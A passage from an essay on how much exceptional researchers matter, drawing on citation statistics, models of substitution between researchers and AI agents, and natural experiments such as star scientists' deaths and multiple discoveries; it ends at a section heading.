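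The share of persistence is also the less certain of the two. Ibrahim and Zaki had no data on package dependencies between January 2020 and August 2022, so they filled the gap by interpolation. This makes impact look smoother, which resembles momentum. Without the interpolated values, the stable factor's share of persistence rose to 35 percent in one half of the sample and 100 percent in the other. A stable factor appeared in every version of the analysis, but Ibrahim and Zaki interpret it as an advantage of position, including visibility on the platform, rather than pure skill.

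They also compared the same people before and after January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, and found no detectable change in the stable factor's weight beyond what ageing would produce. But with only 421 people in the comparison, they could have missed a shift of up to about 0.2 in either direction.

### Ability measured before the career

Fame affects both citations and downloads, so we cannot use them to measure how much of a stable factor is skill. A test that people take before they begin their research careers avoids most of this problem.

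In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students, into adulthood. Each additional point scored, out of a possible 42, was associated with about 2.6 percent more mathematical papers and 4.5 percent more citations, even though the contestants were already the best in their countries. Opportunity mattered too, since contestants from poorer countries later produced less mathematics than those from rich countries with the same scores.

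The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971, gave university entrance tests to gifted children of about 13 and has followed them for decades. Within the top one percent of ability, those in the highest quarter were more likely to publish scientific papers and obtain patents than those in the lowest quarter, even among people with the same degrees. So greater ability still helps among people who are all able enough to be scientists. But most people in the highest quarter never obtained a patent, and a test score at 13 is a poor predictor of who will make a discovery.

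Admissions committees see more evidence than a single test score. In *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?*, Angrist, Diederichs and Ellison (2026) describe the rankings that economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave to applicants for their doctoral programme as "a remarkably strong predictor" of long-run research success. According to the paper's *Data Appendix* (2026), the data for most years include only the 190 to 200 highest-rated applicants. This makes the result more impressive, because prediction is harder within such a narrow group than among all applicants.

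The rankings aren't a pure measure of ability either, since a strong application also reflects good teachers and earlier opportunities. Among applicants with similar rankings, those who graduated from a leading department did better. Other studies of admissions rankings have had mixed results. Inside Higher Ed describes one by Athey and colleagues, in which the rankings didn't significantly predict where graduates found jobs, and another by Grove and Wu, in which they did predict research productivity. Still, together with the Olympiad results, the evidence makes it hard to argue that lasting differences between researchers are only a matter of reputation.

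### From one paper to twenty

Even a small share of skill in a single paper can become a large share of a career, because luck averages out and skill doesn't. If skill explains a share s of the variance in one paper's log impact, and luck is independent from paper to paper, then its share in an average over n papers is:

share = s / (s + (1 − s)/n)

With s = 0.2 and n = 20, this is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.04), or 83 percent. The same scientists' success would therefore look like mostly luck if judged by single papers, but mostly skill if judged by 20-paper averages.

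A field may advance through the sum of many contributions or through a few breakthroughs, so the average is not the only outcome of interest. The table covers scientists who each write 20 papers and uses the variances that Sinatra and colleagues measured. Every outcome is on a logarithmic scale, and the figure for total citations uses a standard approximation.

| Outcome | Share of variance due to Q |
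|---|---|
| Impact of one randomly chosen paper | 18% |
| Impact of the best of 20 papers | 45% |
| Total citations of 20 papers | about 74% |
| Average log impact of 20 papers | 82% |

Even after researchers have written 20 papers each, luck still explains more than half of the differences between their best work, which matters if progress depends mainly on that work. A laboratory that hires whoever made the latest breakthrough will therefore be disappointed more often than one that considers each candidate's whole record.

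The calculation also assumes that every paper is an independent draw, which is not true if there are hot streaks or momentum. If luck comes in runs of four papers, 20 papers contain only five independent draws, and with s = 0.2 the share of skill in the average falls from 83 to 56 percent. A single good run could then be mistaken for a personal factor in a record of that length.

A thousand copies of one AI researcher could produce far more than 20 results, so luck would have almost no effect on their average if each copy pursued different ideas. If they all made the same bet, luck would matter as much as it does for a single attempt. Any part of the original researcher's Q that came from reputation or a good position would not help the copies discover more.

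## When many ordinary researchers can replace one exceptional one

A laboratory that cannot hire or copy an exceptional researcher can try to replace her with several ordinary ones. Whether this works depends on how different people's contributions combine. Counting research labour in efficiency units assumes that it always works, which is right for some research tasks. Other tasks need far more people than this method predicts, and sometimes no number is enough.

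### Sums and products

In the simplest case, contributions add up:

output = q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ

Suppose a laboratory needs people to grade 10,000 answers from a language model. If an exceptional grader gets through 500 a day and an ordinary one 100, five ordinary graders can replace the exceptional one. Economists call such workers perfect substitutes. This arithmetic holds for work that people can split into independent, useful pieces, such as labelling data or running a list of experiments someone else has planned.

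Other projects fail if any part of them fails. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this case in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If cᵢ is the chance that person i does her part correctly, then:

chance of success = c₁ · c₂ · … · cₙ

Shockley's product of abilities can also apply across several people, instead of across several steps in one person's work. A large training run fits this model fairly well, because one mistake in the data or the code can waste the whole run. If ten people each get their part right 95 percent of the time, the run succeeds 60 percent of the time. If they each get it right 99 percent of the time, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Splitting the work among twenty people who are each right 95 percent of the time lowers the success rate to 36 percent.

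In this model, an able person also adds more when their colleagues are able. Replacing someone who is right 95 percent of the time with someone who is right 99 percent of the time raises the team's chance of success by 2.5 percentage points if the other nine members are right 95 percent of the time, and by 3.7 points if they are right 99 percent of the time.

Extra people do help if they check each other's work. If a second ordinary person catches 95 percent of the first one's mistakes, each part is right 99.75 percent of the time and the whole run succeeds 97.5 percent of the time. Twenty ordinary people working in pairs would then beat ten excellent people working alone. But this works only if a colleague of the same ability can see the mistakes.

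Slow tasks can also hold back research. In a model by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the effect of AI on a research field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. When bottlenecks are strong, excelling at one task adds little to overall progress while the others stay slow.

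### The best of many draws

Sometimes only the best result counts. If a laboratory tries a hundred ways to speed up a piece of code and keeps the fastest, the other 99 add nothing. With xᵢ for the value of idea i, a random draw, the formula is:

output = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Many ordinary researchers can replace one exceptional one on tasks that have an easy and reliable test, such as tuning the settings of a training run or searching for a counterexample to a conjecture.

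Suppose the values of ordinary researchers' ideas follow a bell curve. On average, the best of 10 ideas is then 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above. Suppose also that an exceptional researcher's ideas vary just as much but are one standard deviation better on average. The table shows how many ideas ordinary researchers need for their expected best to equal hers.

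| Her ideas | Her expected best | Ordinary ideas needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.54 | about 110 | 11 |
| 100 | 3.51 | about 2,600 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 4.24 | about 52,000 | 52 |

Quantity becomes a worse substitute for quality as the goal gets more ambitious, because the tail of a bell curve shrinks by a larger proportion with each step away from the mean. One attempt by the exceptional researcher is 7 times as likely as one by an ordinary researcher to produce an idea at least two standard deviations above the ordinary mean, and 43 times as likely to produce one at least four standard deviations above it.

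The same ratios apply if the values of ideas are lognormal with σ = 1 and the exceptional researcher's ideas are typically 2.7 times as valuable as an ordinary researcher's, because the logarithms of lognormal values follow a bell curve. Ordinary researchers therefore don't become good substitutes for her just because outcomes are very unequal.

If the value of ideas instead follows a power law, the chance that an idea is worth more than x falls as x^(−a). (This a is one less than the α used for paper counts, which described the number of people *at* a given output rather than above it.) If her ideas are q times as valuable as ordinary ones, each is q^a times as likely to reach any high target. Ordinary researchers therefore need q^a times as many ideas to match her, however many she has. With a = 2, a researcher whose ideas are twice as valuable is worth four ordinary ones, and with a =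 3 she is worth eight.

All of this assumes that the draws are independent, but researchers who have read the same papers tend to have the same ideas. If half the variance comes from a component that all the ideas in a group share, extra draws can exploit only the other half, and the ratio for ten ideas rises from 11 to about 38. Repeated sampling from a single AI model has the same problem. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a laboratory can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar learns something from three, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much because they all learn from the same two.

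Testing ideas also takes resources. A laboratory with enough computing power for 100 experiments can't test 2,600 ideas, however many researchers it has. In the draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham (2025) makes a related point about AI. If the value of every possible design is an independent random draw, intelligence is no help and progress depends only on how many designs one can test. If the designs have hidden structure, intelligence could help a great deal. An exceptional researcher therefore has an advantage only where there is structure to exploit, and that advantage is largest where each test takes a lot of resources.

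### What the tail implies for growth

Growth theorists have used the same mathematics to explain technical progress. In Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), researchers draw ideas at random, and the state of technology is the best idea so far. If the ideas follow a power law, the best of n is proportional to n^(1/a), so every doubling of cumulative research improves technology by the same percentage. The returns parameter r measures the size of that improvement, and r = 1/a if parallel researchers don't duplicate each other's work.

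In this model, an estimate of r therefore implies how many ordinary researchers it takes to match one better researcher. A researcher whose ideas are twice as valuable is worth 2^(1/r) ordinary researchers, which is four at r = 0.5 but only about 1.4 at r = 2. High returns to research would mean that good ideas are common enough for many ordinary researchers to find them.

With a bell curve, steady growth in the number of draws brings slower and slower progress. Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation is the basis of most estimates of r, showed in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) that progress can still be steady if ideas are combinations of ingredients. Twenty ingredients allow about a million combinations and thirty allow about a billion, so the number of draws can grow much faster than the number of ingredients. But someone has to work out which combinations are good. If their values are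 normally distributed, the ratio in the table keeps rising as the number of combinations grows, and a researcher who can tell in advance which are worth trying becomes harder and harder to replace.

Whether many ordinary researchers can replace one exceptional one depends mostly on the tail of the distribution of idea quality. For algorithms, this tail is hard to measure because researchers rarely publish failed ideas, so there is usually no record of how many attempts each success took.

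### A shared pool of ideas

The models so far let everyone reach any idea, given enough attempts. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop this assumption. They compare research to picking apples from a tree. A human can reach every apple, while an AI agent picks faster or more cheaply but reaches only the lower ones. If h is the share of apples within the agent's reach, then:

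apples left = h · e^(−f_H·x_H − f_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−f_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and f_H and f_A are the rates at which they find apples. The exponentials come from assuming that everyone searches independently and finds apples in proportion to how many are left within reach. The number of apples found by each extra picker of the same height therefore falls exponentially.

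The same algebra works for two groups of people. Suppose every researcher finds about a tenth of the remaining ideas within her reach each year. Exceptional researchers can reach all ideas and ordinary ones 60 percent of them. Over one year:

- 1.7 ordinary researchers find as much as one exceptional researcher.
- 11 find as much as five.
- 45 find as much as nine.
- No number finds as much as ten, because ten exceptional researchers find 63 percent of all ideas.

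A manager who replaced exceptional researchers with ordinary ones on a small scale would find that two ordinary researchers are worth more than one exceptional one, but only while easy ideas remained.

Cunningham and Shetty conclude that "two agents are not as good as two humans", even when one AI agent is as good as one human. An agent progresses quickly and then stalls, and the human overtakes it. They suggest measuring an agent's ability by the point at which a human with the same budget catches up. From a loose reading of the evidence, they estimate that this point was between a week and a month of professional work as of March 2026.

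The best plan in the apple-picking model is to spend on agents first and then switch to humans. If agents can reach 60% of the apples (h = 0.6) and find them five times as fast per dollar as humans do, the switch comes when agents have picked five sixths of the apples they can reach. Every later dollar goes to humans, however large the budget. Agents that can reach more apples move the switching point, so each new generation of AI models would bring a burst of progress.

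Cunningham and Shetty find some support for the idea of low and high apples in a public contest to train a small language model, GPT-2, as fast as possible. One human entry, a new optimiser called Muon, cut training time by 21 percent, and the developers of much larger models later adopted it. Two of the entries credited to AI systems saved about 1.2 and 0.9 percent with standard programming techniques. These are only a handful of cases, and because AI systems were improving quickly, they show the limits of agents in early 2026 rather than their limits now.

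The model's assumptions are also debatable. Epoch AI points out that researchers can coordinate somewhat and differ from one another, so they needn't all search the same branches. The model also omits both the cost of experiments and the discoveries that bring further discoveries within a researcher's reach. If exceptional researchers open up new fields where ordinary ones can then work, the two groups are complements, so having more of one makes the other more valuable.

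### Ortega and Newton

Sociologists of science have argued for decades about whether progress needs average scientists. The "Ortega hypothesis" holds that great discoveries rest on the small contributions of many average scientists. The rival "Newton hypothesis", named after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, holds that great discoveries rest on earlier great discoveries.

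Cole and Cole (1972), in *The Ortega Hypothesis*, tested the first of these by looking at whose work physicists cite. Nintil, a blog about science and its funding, summarises their figures. Of the citations in the most cited paper of each of 84 physicists, 60 percent went to researchers at nine leading departments, which employed 21 percent of all physicists. Per head, physicists in those departments received more than five times as many of these citations as the rest. Less important papers also relied mostly on eminent scientists. The Coles tentatively concluded that physics could train fewer people without slowing down.

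The Coles admitted that some of the work cited in important papers came from outside the elite, but argued that it had many "functional equivalents", meaning that plenty of other people could have done it. That may be true of each contribution alone, but somebody still has to do the work. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann might have managed with a different set of minor papers, but not without any.

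Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) ran a much larger test in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*. They sorted nearly 870,000 papers published in 2003, and the works those papers cited, by citation count. If the Ortega hypothesis were true, highly cited papers and average papers would cite medium-impact work equally often. Instead, in all four broad fields, highly cited papers cited other highly cited papers more often than average papers did. The pattern was strong in the life and health sciences and much weaker in the social sciences and in the physical sciences, which included computer science.

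To test whether authors simply cite whatever is already famous, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new to have a reputation, and got nearly the same result. But they note that a good part of the work cited in top papers was of medium impact, and that nobody knows whether the top papers could have appeared without it.

Citations are also an incomplete record of influence. *Problems of citation analysis* (MacRoberts and MacRoberts, 2010) compared biogeography articles with their reference lists and found that the lists omitted most of the influences on the articles. Some of the omitted work is used extensively but rarely cited. Citation counts would therefore underrate the ordinary researchers whom the Ortega hypothesis is about.

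The Ortega hypothesis got its name through careless citing. For *Secondary and Tertiary Citing* (1995), Hoerman and Nowicke checked the book by the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset and found that he did not distinguish elite scientists from average ones. He thought all modern scientists were narrow specialists who belonged to the mediocre masses. The Coles had altered the passage they quoted and given the wrong page number. Hoerman and Nowicke found such errors repeated in later work by people who had evidently copied the reference without opening the book.

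Stephen Cole later changed his mind about cutting the number of scientists. *Little science, big science revisited* (Cole and Meyer, 1985) examined the boom and bust in the hiring of American physicists between 1963 and 1975. If departments had hired weaker people during the boom, a smaller share of those cohorts should have produced work that anyone cited. The share stayed about the same, so the number of contributing physicists rose in proportion to the number hired. That contradicts Price's view that good scientists become rarer as a field grows. However, the test counted anyone with at least one citation in the first three years, which is a low standard. It shows that the extra physicists were about as good as the others, but gives little evidence on whether a dozen of them could replace an exceptional physicist such as Gell-Mann.

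None of these studies measures what happens when exceptional or ordinary researchers are missing. Measuring that requires natural experiments, such as the sudden death of a leading scientist.

### Small teams and large teams

Another body of work compares papers by small and large teams. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2019, studied some 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Larger teams received more citations, but their work scored lower on a disruption index:

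D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

N_F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, N_B the number that cite both, and N_R the number that cite only its references. If 60 later works cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 120 cite only its references, D is (60 − 20)/200, or 0.2. A high score means the paper replaced earlier work, and a low score means it added to that work. If the index is sound, adding people to a project helps develop existing ideas but is a poor way to produce new ones.

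Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the index is unsound. Large teams cite more references, and a long reference list automatically lowers D because later papers are more likely to cite at least one of the same references. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of all sizes had similar lists, the pattern reversed and larger teams scored higher. They also devised a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores. It separated prize-winning papers and other recognised breakthroughs from ordinary papers far better than D did. Scores on the new index also rose with team size, from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

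The new index has its own weakness, because papers score higher when they are cited more than their references. A paper with 10,000 citations whose references have 100 each scores at least 0.98, regardless of its effect on its field. Prize-winning papers and papers by large teams both have very many citations, so both results may partly reflect citation counts.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025) defend the original finding in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reporting that small teams remain more disruptive after allowing for the length of reference lists, citation impact and date. They add that small teams' disruptive work often takes a decade or more to show, so counting only five years of citations can make large teams look more disruptive. But Huang and Xie find that the uncorrected index favours small teams even over two and five years, and that the corrected index favours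 large teams even over thirty. The question is open, and it is no longer safe to rely on the claim that small teams are more disruptive.

Even a settled answer would not show how many ordinary researchers can replace an exceptional one. Both sides compare one paper by a large team with one paper by a small team, but ten people who write a paper together could have written several papers separately. Large teams may also have more money and equipment, and able scientists may find it easier to recruit large teams. Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes. This controls for lasting differences between authors, but not for differences between the projects they chose to do alone and those they chose to do with others.

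## What happens when leading scientists die, leave or arrive

Leading scientists tend to have able colleagues, good equipment and promising topics, so a group's success doesn't prove that its leading scientist caused it. Economists therefore look for events that remove or add scientists for reasons unrelated to their research, such as a sudden death, a political purge or the opening of a border. They compare how output changed among people affected by the event with how it changed among similar people who weren't, and treat the difference as the effect.

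### A star's coauthors

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 American life scientists who died suddenly at 67 or younger while still doing research. These stars were in roughly the top 5 percent of their profession, judged by citations, grants, patents and honours. The economists matched each of about 5,000 of the stars' coauthors at medical schools with a similar scientist whose own star coauthor had not died. They measured how many papers each person wrote, giving more weight to papers in highly cited journals.

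After the star died, the coauthors' output fell by about 8 percent relative to the comparison group, or by about 5 percent excluding papers written with the star. The decline took three or four years to become clear and showed no sign of reversing.

This effect is surprisingly large, given how slight most of the ties were. The typical coauthor had written a single paper with the star, and on average the last joint paper was nine years old. Frequent coauthors did not lose significantly more than occasional ones, and people at the star's own institution lost no more than people elsewhere. But the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost about ten percentage points more than the rest.

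*Superstar Extinction* attributes the decline in coauthors' output after a star's death mostly to the loss of the star's ideas, not to the loss of help with grants. Coauthors of stars with ties to grant panels did not lose more output than others. Output fell by about 11 percent for coauthors of the most cited stars and 3 percent for the rest, although that difference is only weakly significant. The paper therefore suggests that the deaths of less distinguished scientists would cause a smaller loss.

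Small losses across many coauthors can add up to more than the loss of the star's own papers. Each star had about 47 coauthors in the data. If each coauthor loses 5 percent of their independent output, the total loss is about 2.4 times an average coauthor's output, whereas the stars had published only about 1.6 times as many papers as their average coauthor. This rough count leaves out anyone who gained from the death.

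### Outsiders who move in

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for those gains. They studied 452 star scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, 41 percent of them suddenly. They defined a narrow subfield around each recent paper from a star's laboratory, made up of the articles closest to it in subject. They compared these 3,076 subfields with about 31,000 subfields around papers by stars who had not died, and excluded the stars' own papers from the counts.

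After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so in a subfield with 100 papers a year, their output would fall from 11 to about 9, while everyone else's would rise from 89 to about 97. Total output rose by an estimated 5 percent, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

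The 20.7 percent figure is larger than the 8 percent in the earlier study partly because it includes only papers in the star's subfield, and some collaborators presumably moved to other topics.

Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took on its central questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere. The number of their papers in the top 1 percent by citations rose by about 38 percent, while the number that were rarely cited did not rise.

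The stars may have been keeping newcomers out, but they did not do it by controlling funding or journals, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a federal grant panel and another three had edited a journal. The influx of newcomers was larger where the star had been more eminent, and seemed smaller where the star's collaborators held influential positions or formed a close-knit group. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders avoid challenging a famous scientist in her own subfield. These comparisons between kinds of subfield are only correlations, and several of the differences are not statistically significant.

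The newcomers' total output did not rise. Their papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written in other subfields, so a subfield can recover from a star's death without science as a whole recovering. The subfields that gained most had also been losing momentum in the star's last years, so the result is a poor guide to the star's value at her peak.

### Partners who were not stars

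Inventors can suffer from losing a collaborator even if that collaborator was not exceptional. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) linked American patent and tax records and found 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They paired each with a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents. They then compared the two groups' co-inventors, about 14,000 for one group and 13,000 for the other.

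Eight years after a co-inventor died, the survivors were earning 4 percent less than they otherwise would have, and their citation-weighted patent count was 15 percent lower. Yet the inventors who died had applied for only 2.5 patents on average.

In this study, unlike in *Superstar Extinction*, close partners lost far more than distant ones. Most of the decline was in inventions the pair could no longer make together, and other inventors at the same firm showed no such decline. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that two people who work together build up experience useful only to that partnership, so the survivor has to start again with someone else.

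Losing any practised collaborator could cause some of the drop in output that follows a star's death, so the drop doesn't prove that the star was exceptional. But this can hardly explain most of the decline among the life scientists, who had typically stopped writing with the star years before the death.

### Dismissals and bombs in Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities. A decade later, Allied bombs destroyed many of the same universities' buildings. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2016) used the two events to compare the value of people and facilities. Science departments varied in how many people and buildings they lost, so he could relate the size of the loss to the later change in output.

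Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations and did lasting damage, while losing the same share of its buildings lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, from which the department recovered. Dismissing star scientists did much more harm than dismissing others. In an interview with the research-data company Clarivate, Waldinger said the dismissals "effectively killed departments, even in the very long run".

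*War and Science in Ukraine* reports that 22 percent of Ukraine's top universities have suffered physical destruction in the war, but that the loss of people seems to be the main reason research there has declined.

Waldinger also used the dismissals to study how losing professors affects doctoral students. *Quality Matters*, his 2010 study of mathematics, compared students in departments that had lost eminent professors with students in departments that had not. A one-standard-deviation fall in faculty quality lowered a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and the chance of ever becoming a full professor by 10 points.

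In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger compared physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed after colleagues were driven out with others whose departments had lost nobody. He found no effect on the productivity of those who stayed, even when the departed colleagues were among the best in their field. However, Jaravel and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work in which losing a coauthor of average quality cut a researcher's output by 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry.

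Departments declined for decades even though the remaining professors worked as well as before. This was probably because the departments lost the dismissed scientists' own work, and the universities evidently did not find equally good scientists to fill the vacant posts.

### Chemists and mathematicians who arrived

Many of the dismissed chemists went to the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compares patenting by American inventors in the émigrés' fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to boom anyway, so the paper repeats the analysis using the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, and again finds a substantial increase. The increase came mostly from inventors who were new to those fields,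 rather than from greater productivity among those already there.

Hundreds of Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. They had been kept fairly isolated, and they were strong in some branches of mathematics and weak in others. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared Americans in the branches where the newcomers were strong with Americans in other branches. Those who faced the most competition published less, moved more often to lower-ranked institutions and wrote fewer outstanding papers. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the decline, so there was little sign that the total output of American mathematics had grown.

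The two results probably differ because American universities had a nearly fixed number of posts for mathematicians and the leading journals had a nearly fixed number of pages, whereas no rule limits how many chemical patents inventors can obtain in a year. A newcomer who took a post or filled those pages left less for someone else. The limit on pages also restricts what the study can show about quality, because the number of papers can hardly rise even if every new paper is better than the one it displaces.

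### Own output, spillover and crowding out

These findings seem to conflict. Stars look irreplaceable to their coauthors and to their departments, but fields fill up again after they die, and new arrivals can leave their colleagues worse off. The conflict mostly disappears once one divides a researcher's contribution into three parts:

net contribution = own output + spillover − crowding out

Own output is what she discovers herself, though it counts for less if a rival would soon have made the same discovery. Spillover is what others achieve because of her ideas, advice or training. Crowding out is what others fail to achieve because she uses funds, posts or attention that they would have used. Researcher quality, q, as most studies measure it, covers only the first part. The outcomes in the natural experiments cover different combinations:

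| Outcome | Own output | Spillover | Crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent papers by a star's coauthors | No | Yes | Only among coauthors |
| Other people's papers in a star's subfield | No | Yes | Within the subfield |
| Output of a German department | Yes | Within the department | For posts in the department |
| American patents in émigrés' fields | No | Yes | Within the field |
| Papers by American mathematicians | No | Yes | For posts and journal pages |

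When a leading life scientist dies, the papers she would have written are lost, and her coauthors publish less without the benefit of her work. Outsiders have more room in her field, so they shift some of their work into it, but they write about as much as before. The total number of papers therefore falls. Science could still gain knowledge if the outsiders' work in her field is worth much more than the work they gave up to do it. Azoulay and colleagues do not claim to know whether it is, and think that a leading scientist's contribution over a whole career is probably positive.

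None of these outcomes shows how many ordinary researchers would equal one star. They also do not settle the Ortega hypothesis, because none shows what happens when a field loses its average scientists and keeps its stars.

### A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips

Azoulay and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to industrial research or to fields that depend on scarce equipment. No study of this kind comes from an AI laboratory, so what follows is inference.

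Crowding out should carry over most directly. If a laboratory's experiment compute is fixed, each experiment one researcher runs displaces someone else's, much as each paper in a full journal displaces another. Suppose 100 researchers share enough chips for 1,000 experiments a year, and one experiment in ten gives a useful result, so the laboratory gets 100 useful results a year. Then an exceptional researcher joins, and three in ten of her experiments give a useful result.

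| New researcher | Extra results with chips for ten more experiments | Extra results with no new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (one success in ten) | 1 | 0 |
| Exceptional (three successes in ten) | 3 | 2 |

If the laboratory gets no new chips, an ordinary recruit adds nothing, because her experiments replace equally good ones. The exceptional recruit still adds two results a year. Fixed compute therefore lowers the value of both recruits but raises the value of quality relative to quantity. This example assumes that the laboratory already has more ideas than it can test. If chips were idle for lack of good ideas, ordinary recruits would help too.

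The chip shortage should limit spillover less, since passing on an idea takes little computing power. If the exceptional researcher's advice raised everyone's success rate from 10 to 10.5 percent, the laboratory would gain about five results a year, more than she contributes through her own experiments. But in the studies of coauthors and colleagues, the people who benefited from a star had usually worked with or learned from that scientist and shared the same subject, which suggests that sharing a building with her colleagues would not be enough.

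A famous scientist could deter other researchers less in a laboratory than in an academic field, because a manager can reserve chips for people who disagree with the scientist. The effect could also be stronger. Azoulay and colleagues expect access rules to tend to favour insiders where equipment is scarce and expensive, so a star's allies could keep control of the chips after she has gone, leaving an outsider with a better idea no way to test it.

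Waldinger's ratio between people and buildings is the result that should carry over least to AI research. A German mathematician could keep proving theorems after a bomb destroyed his office, and even laboratory science in the 1940s needed far less equipment than AI research does now. An AI lab that lost a tenth of its chips would have to cancel experiments immediately, and might not be able to replace the chips as easily as German universities replaced their buildings.

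## Would the discovery have been made anyway?

Losing a leading scientist sets a field back less if someone else would soon have made the same discoveries. A scientist's counterfactual contribution to a discovery is how much later it would have come without her. A discovery that several people make independently is called a multiple, and one that only one person or team makes is called a singleton.

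Suppose rivals would reach the result at a constant rate of k per year. The chance that nobody has reached it after t years is then e^(−kt), and the expected delay is 1/k years. The expected delay is two years at k = 0.5 and 20 years at k = 0.05. New tools and knowledge often make a discovery easier over time. If k starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.1 each year, the expected delay is about three years instead of ten.

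The value of avoiding a delay also depends on the size of the discovery. If a new method doubles software efficiency and arrives two years early, the field gets twice as much from its chips for two years. The only lasting gain is whatever people built with the extra efficiency in those two years.

### Merton's multiples

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 such cases. Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed* notes that Ogburn and Thomas thought the list could grow considerably.

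Robert Merton, the sociologist behind the Matthew effect, claimed in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), meaning discoveries that several people make independently. In his view, some discoveries have only one discoverer because once one person publishes, everyone else who was on the way to the result stops. When Henry Cavendish left many of his discoveries unpublished, other people made them again. The historian John Hedley Brooke recounts that Merton also pointed to how much scientists care about being first, which would make little sense if they had no rivals.

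Merton still thought great scientists mattered. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he described a genius as someone whose discoveries would all have been made eventually, but only by many other people combined. His best example was the physicist Lord Kelvin, who reported at least 32 discoveries that were also made independently by others, 30 people in total. If each discovery would have come five years later without Kelvin, he brought them forward by a total of 160 years, compared with five for someone who made only one.

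However, the thirty included Hermann von Helmholtz and Lord Rayleigh, so the number doesn't show how many ordinary physicists would equal one Kelvin. The thirty also made other discoveries, and they would have had less time for their own problems if they had spent more on Kelvin's.

### How many multiples chance would produce

Merton himself warned that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified well. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. The psychologist Dean Simonton used a chance model that includes the failures. Many researchers try for each possible discovery, each with a small chance of success, and the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution:

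P(n) = e^(−μ) · μ^n / n!

Here n is the number of people who independently make a given discovery, and μ is the average of n over all possible discoveries. If ten researchers each had a 10 percent chance of making any given discovery, μ would be 1. The table compares the model at μ = 1 with the 264 multiples that Merton collected.

| Independent discoverers | Share of possible discoveries, μ = 1 | Share of multiples, μ = 1 | Share of Merton's multiples |
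|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | – | – |
| One | 37% | – | – |
| Two | 18% | 70% | 68% |
| Three | 6% | 23% | 19% |
| Four or more | 2% | 7% | 13% |

When each possible discovery is made by one person on average (μ = 1), 37 percent are made by nobody, 37 percent by exactly one person, and 26 percent by two or more people. A historian never sees the first group. Of the discoveries she does see, 42 percent are multiples, so she might well conclude that discoveries are inevitable. Kelly (2010) takes Simonton's work on the Ogburn and Thomas list as evidence that inventors are interchangeable. Inventors are interchangeable in this model too, so interchangeability does not make every discovery inevitable.

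The model doesn't fit the largest multiples. Merton had 11 cases with six or more discoverers, but a Poisson distribution with μ = 1 predicts fewer than one. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found the same long tail in Merton's cases, in 1,434 cases collected by Simonton, and in two modern data sets. The obvious explanation is that some problems attract far more people than others.

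Li and colleagues still see their result as support for Merton's view that discoveries are inevitable. But if the average number of discoverers, μ, varies between problems, a larger share of possible discoveries may never happen. Suppose μ is 0.1 for half of possible discoveries and 1.9 for the other half, so that the overall average is still 1. Multiples now make up 60 percent of actual discoveries, but 53 percent of possible discoveries never happen.

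### What counts as the same discovery

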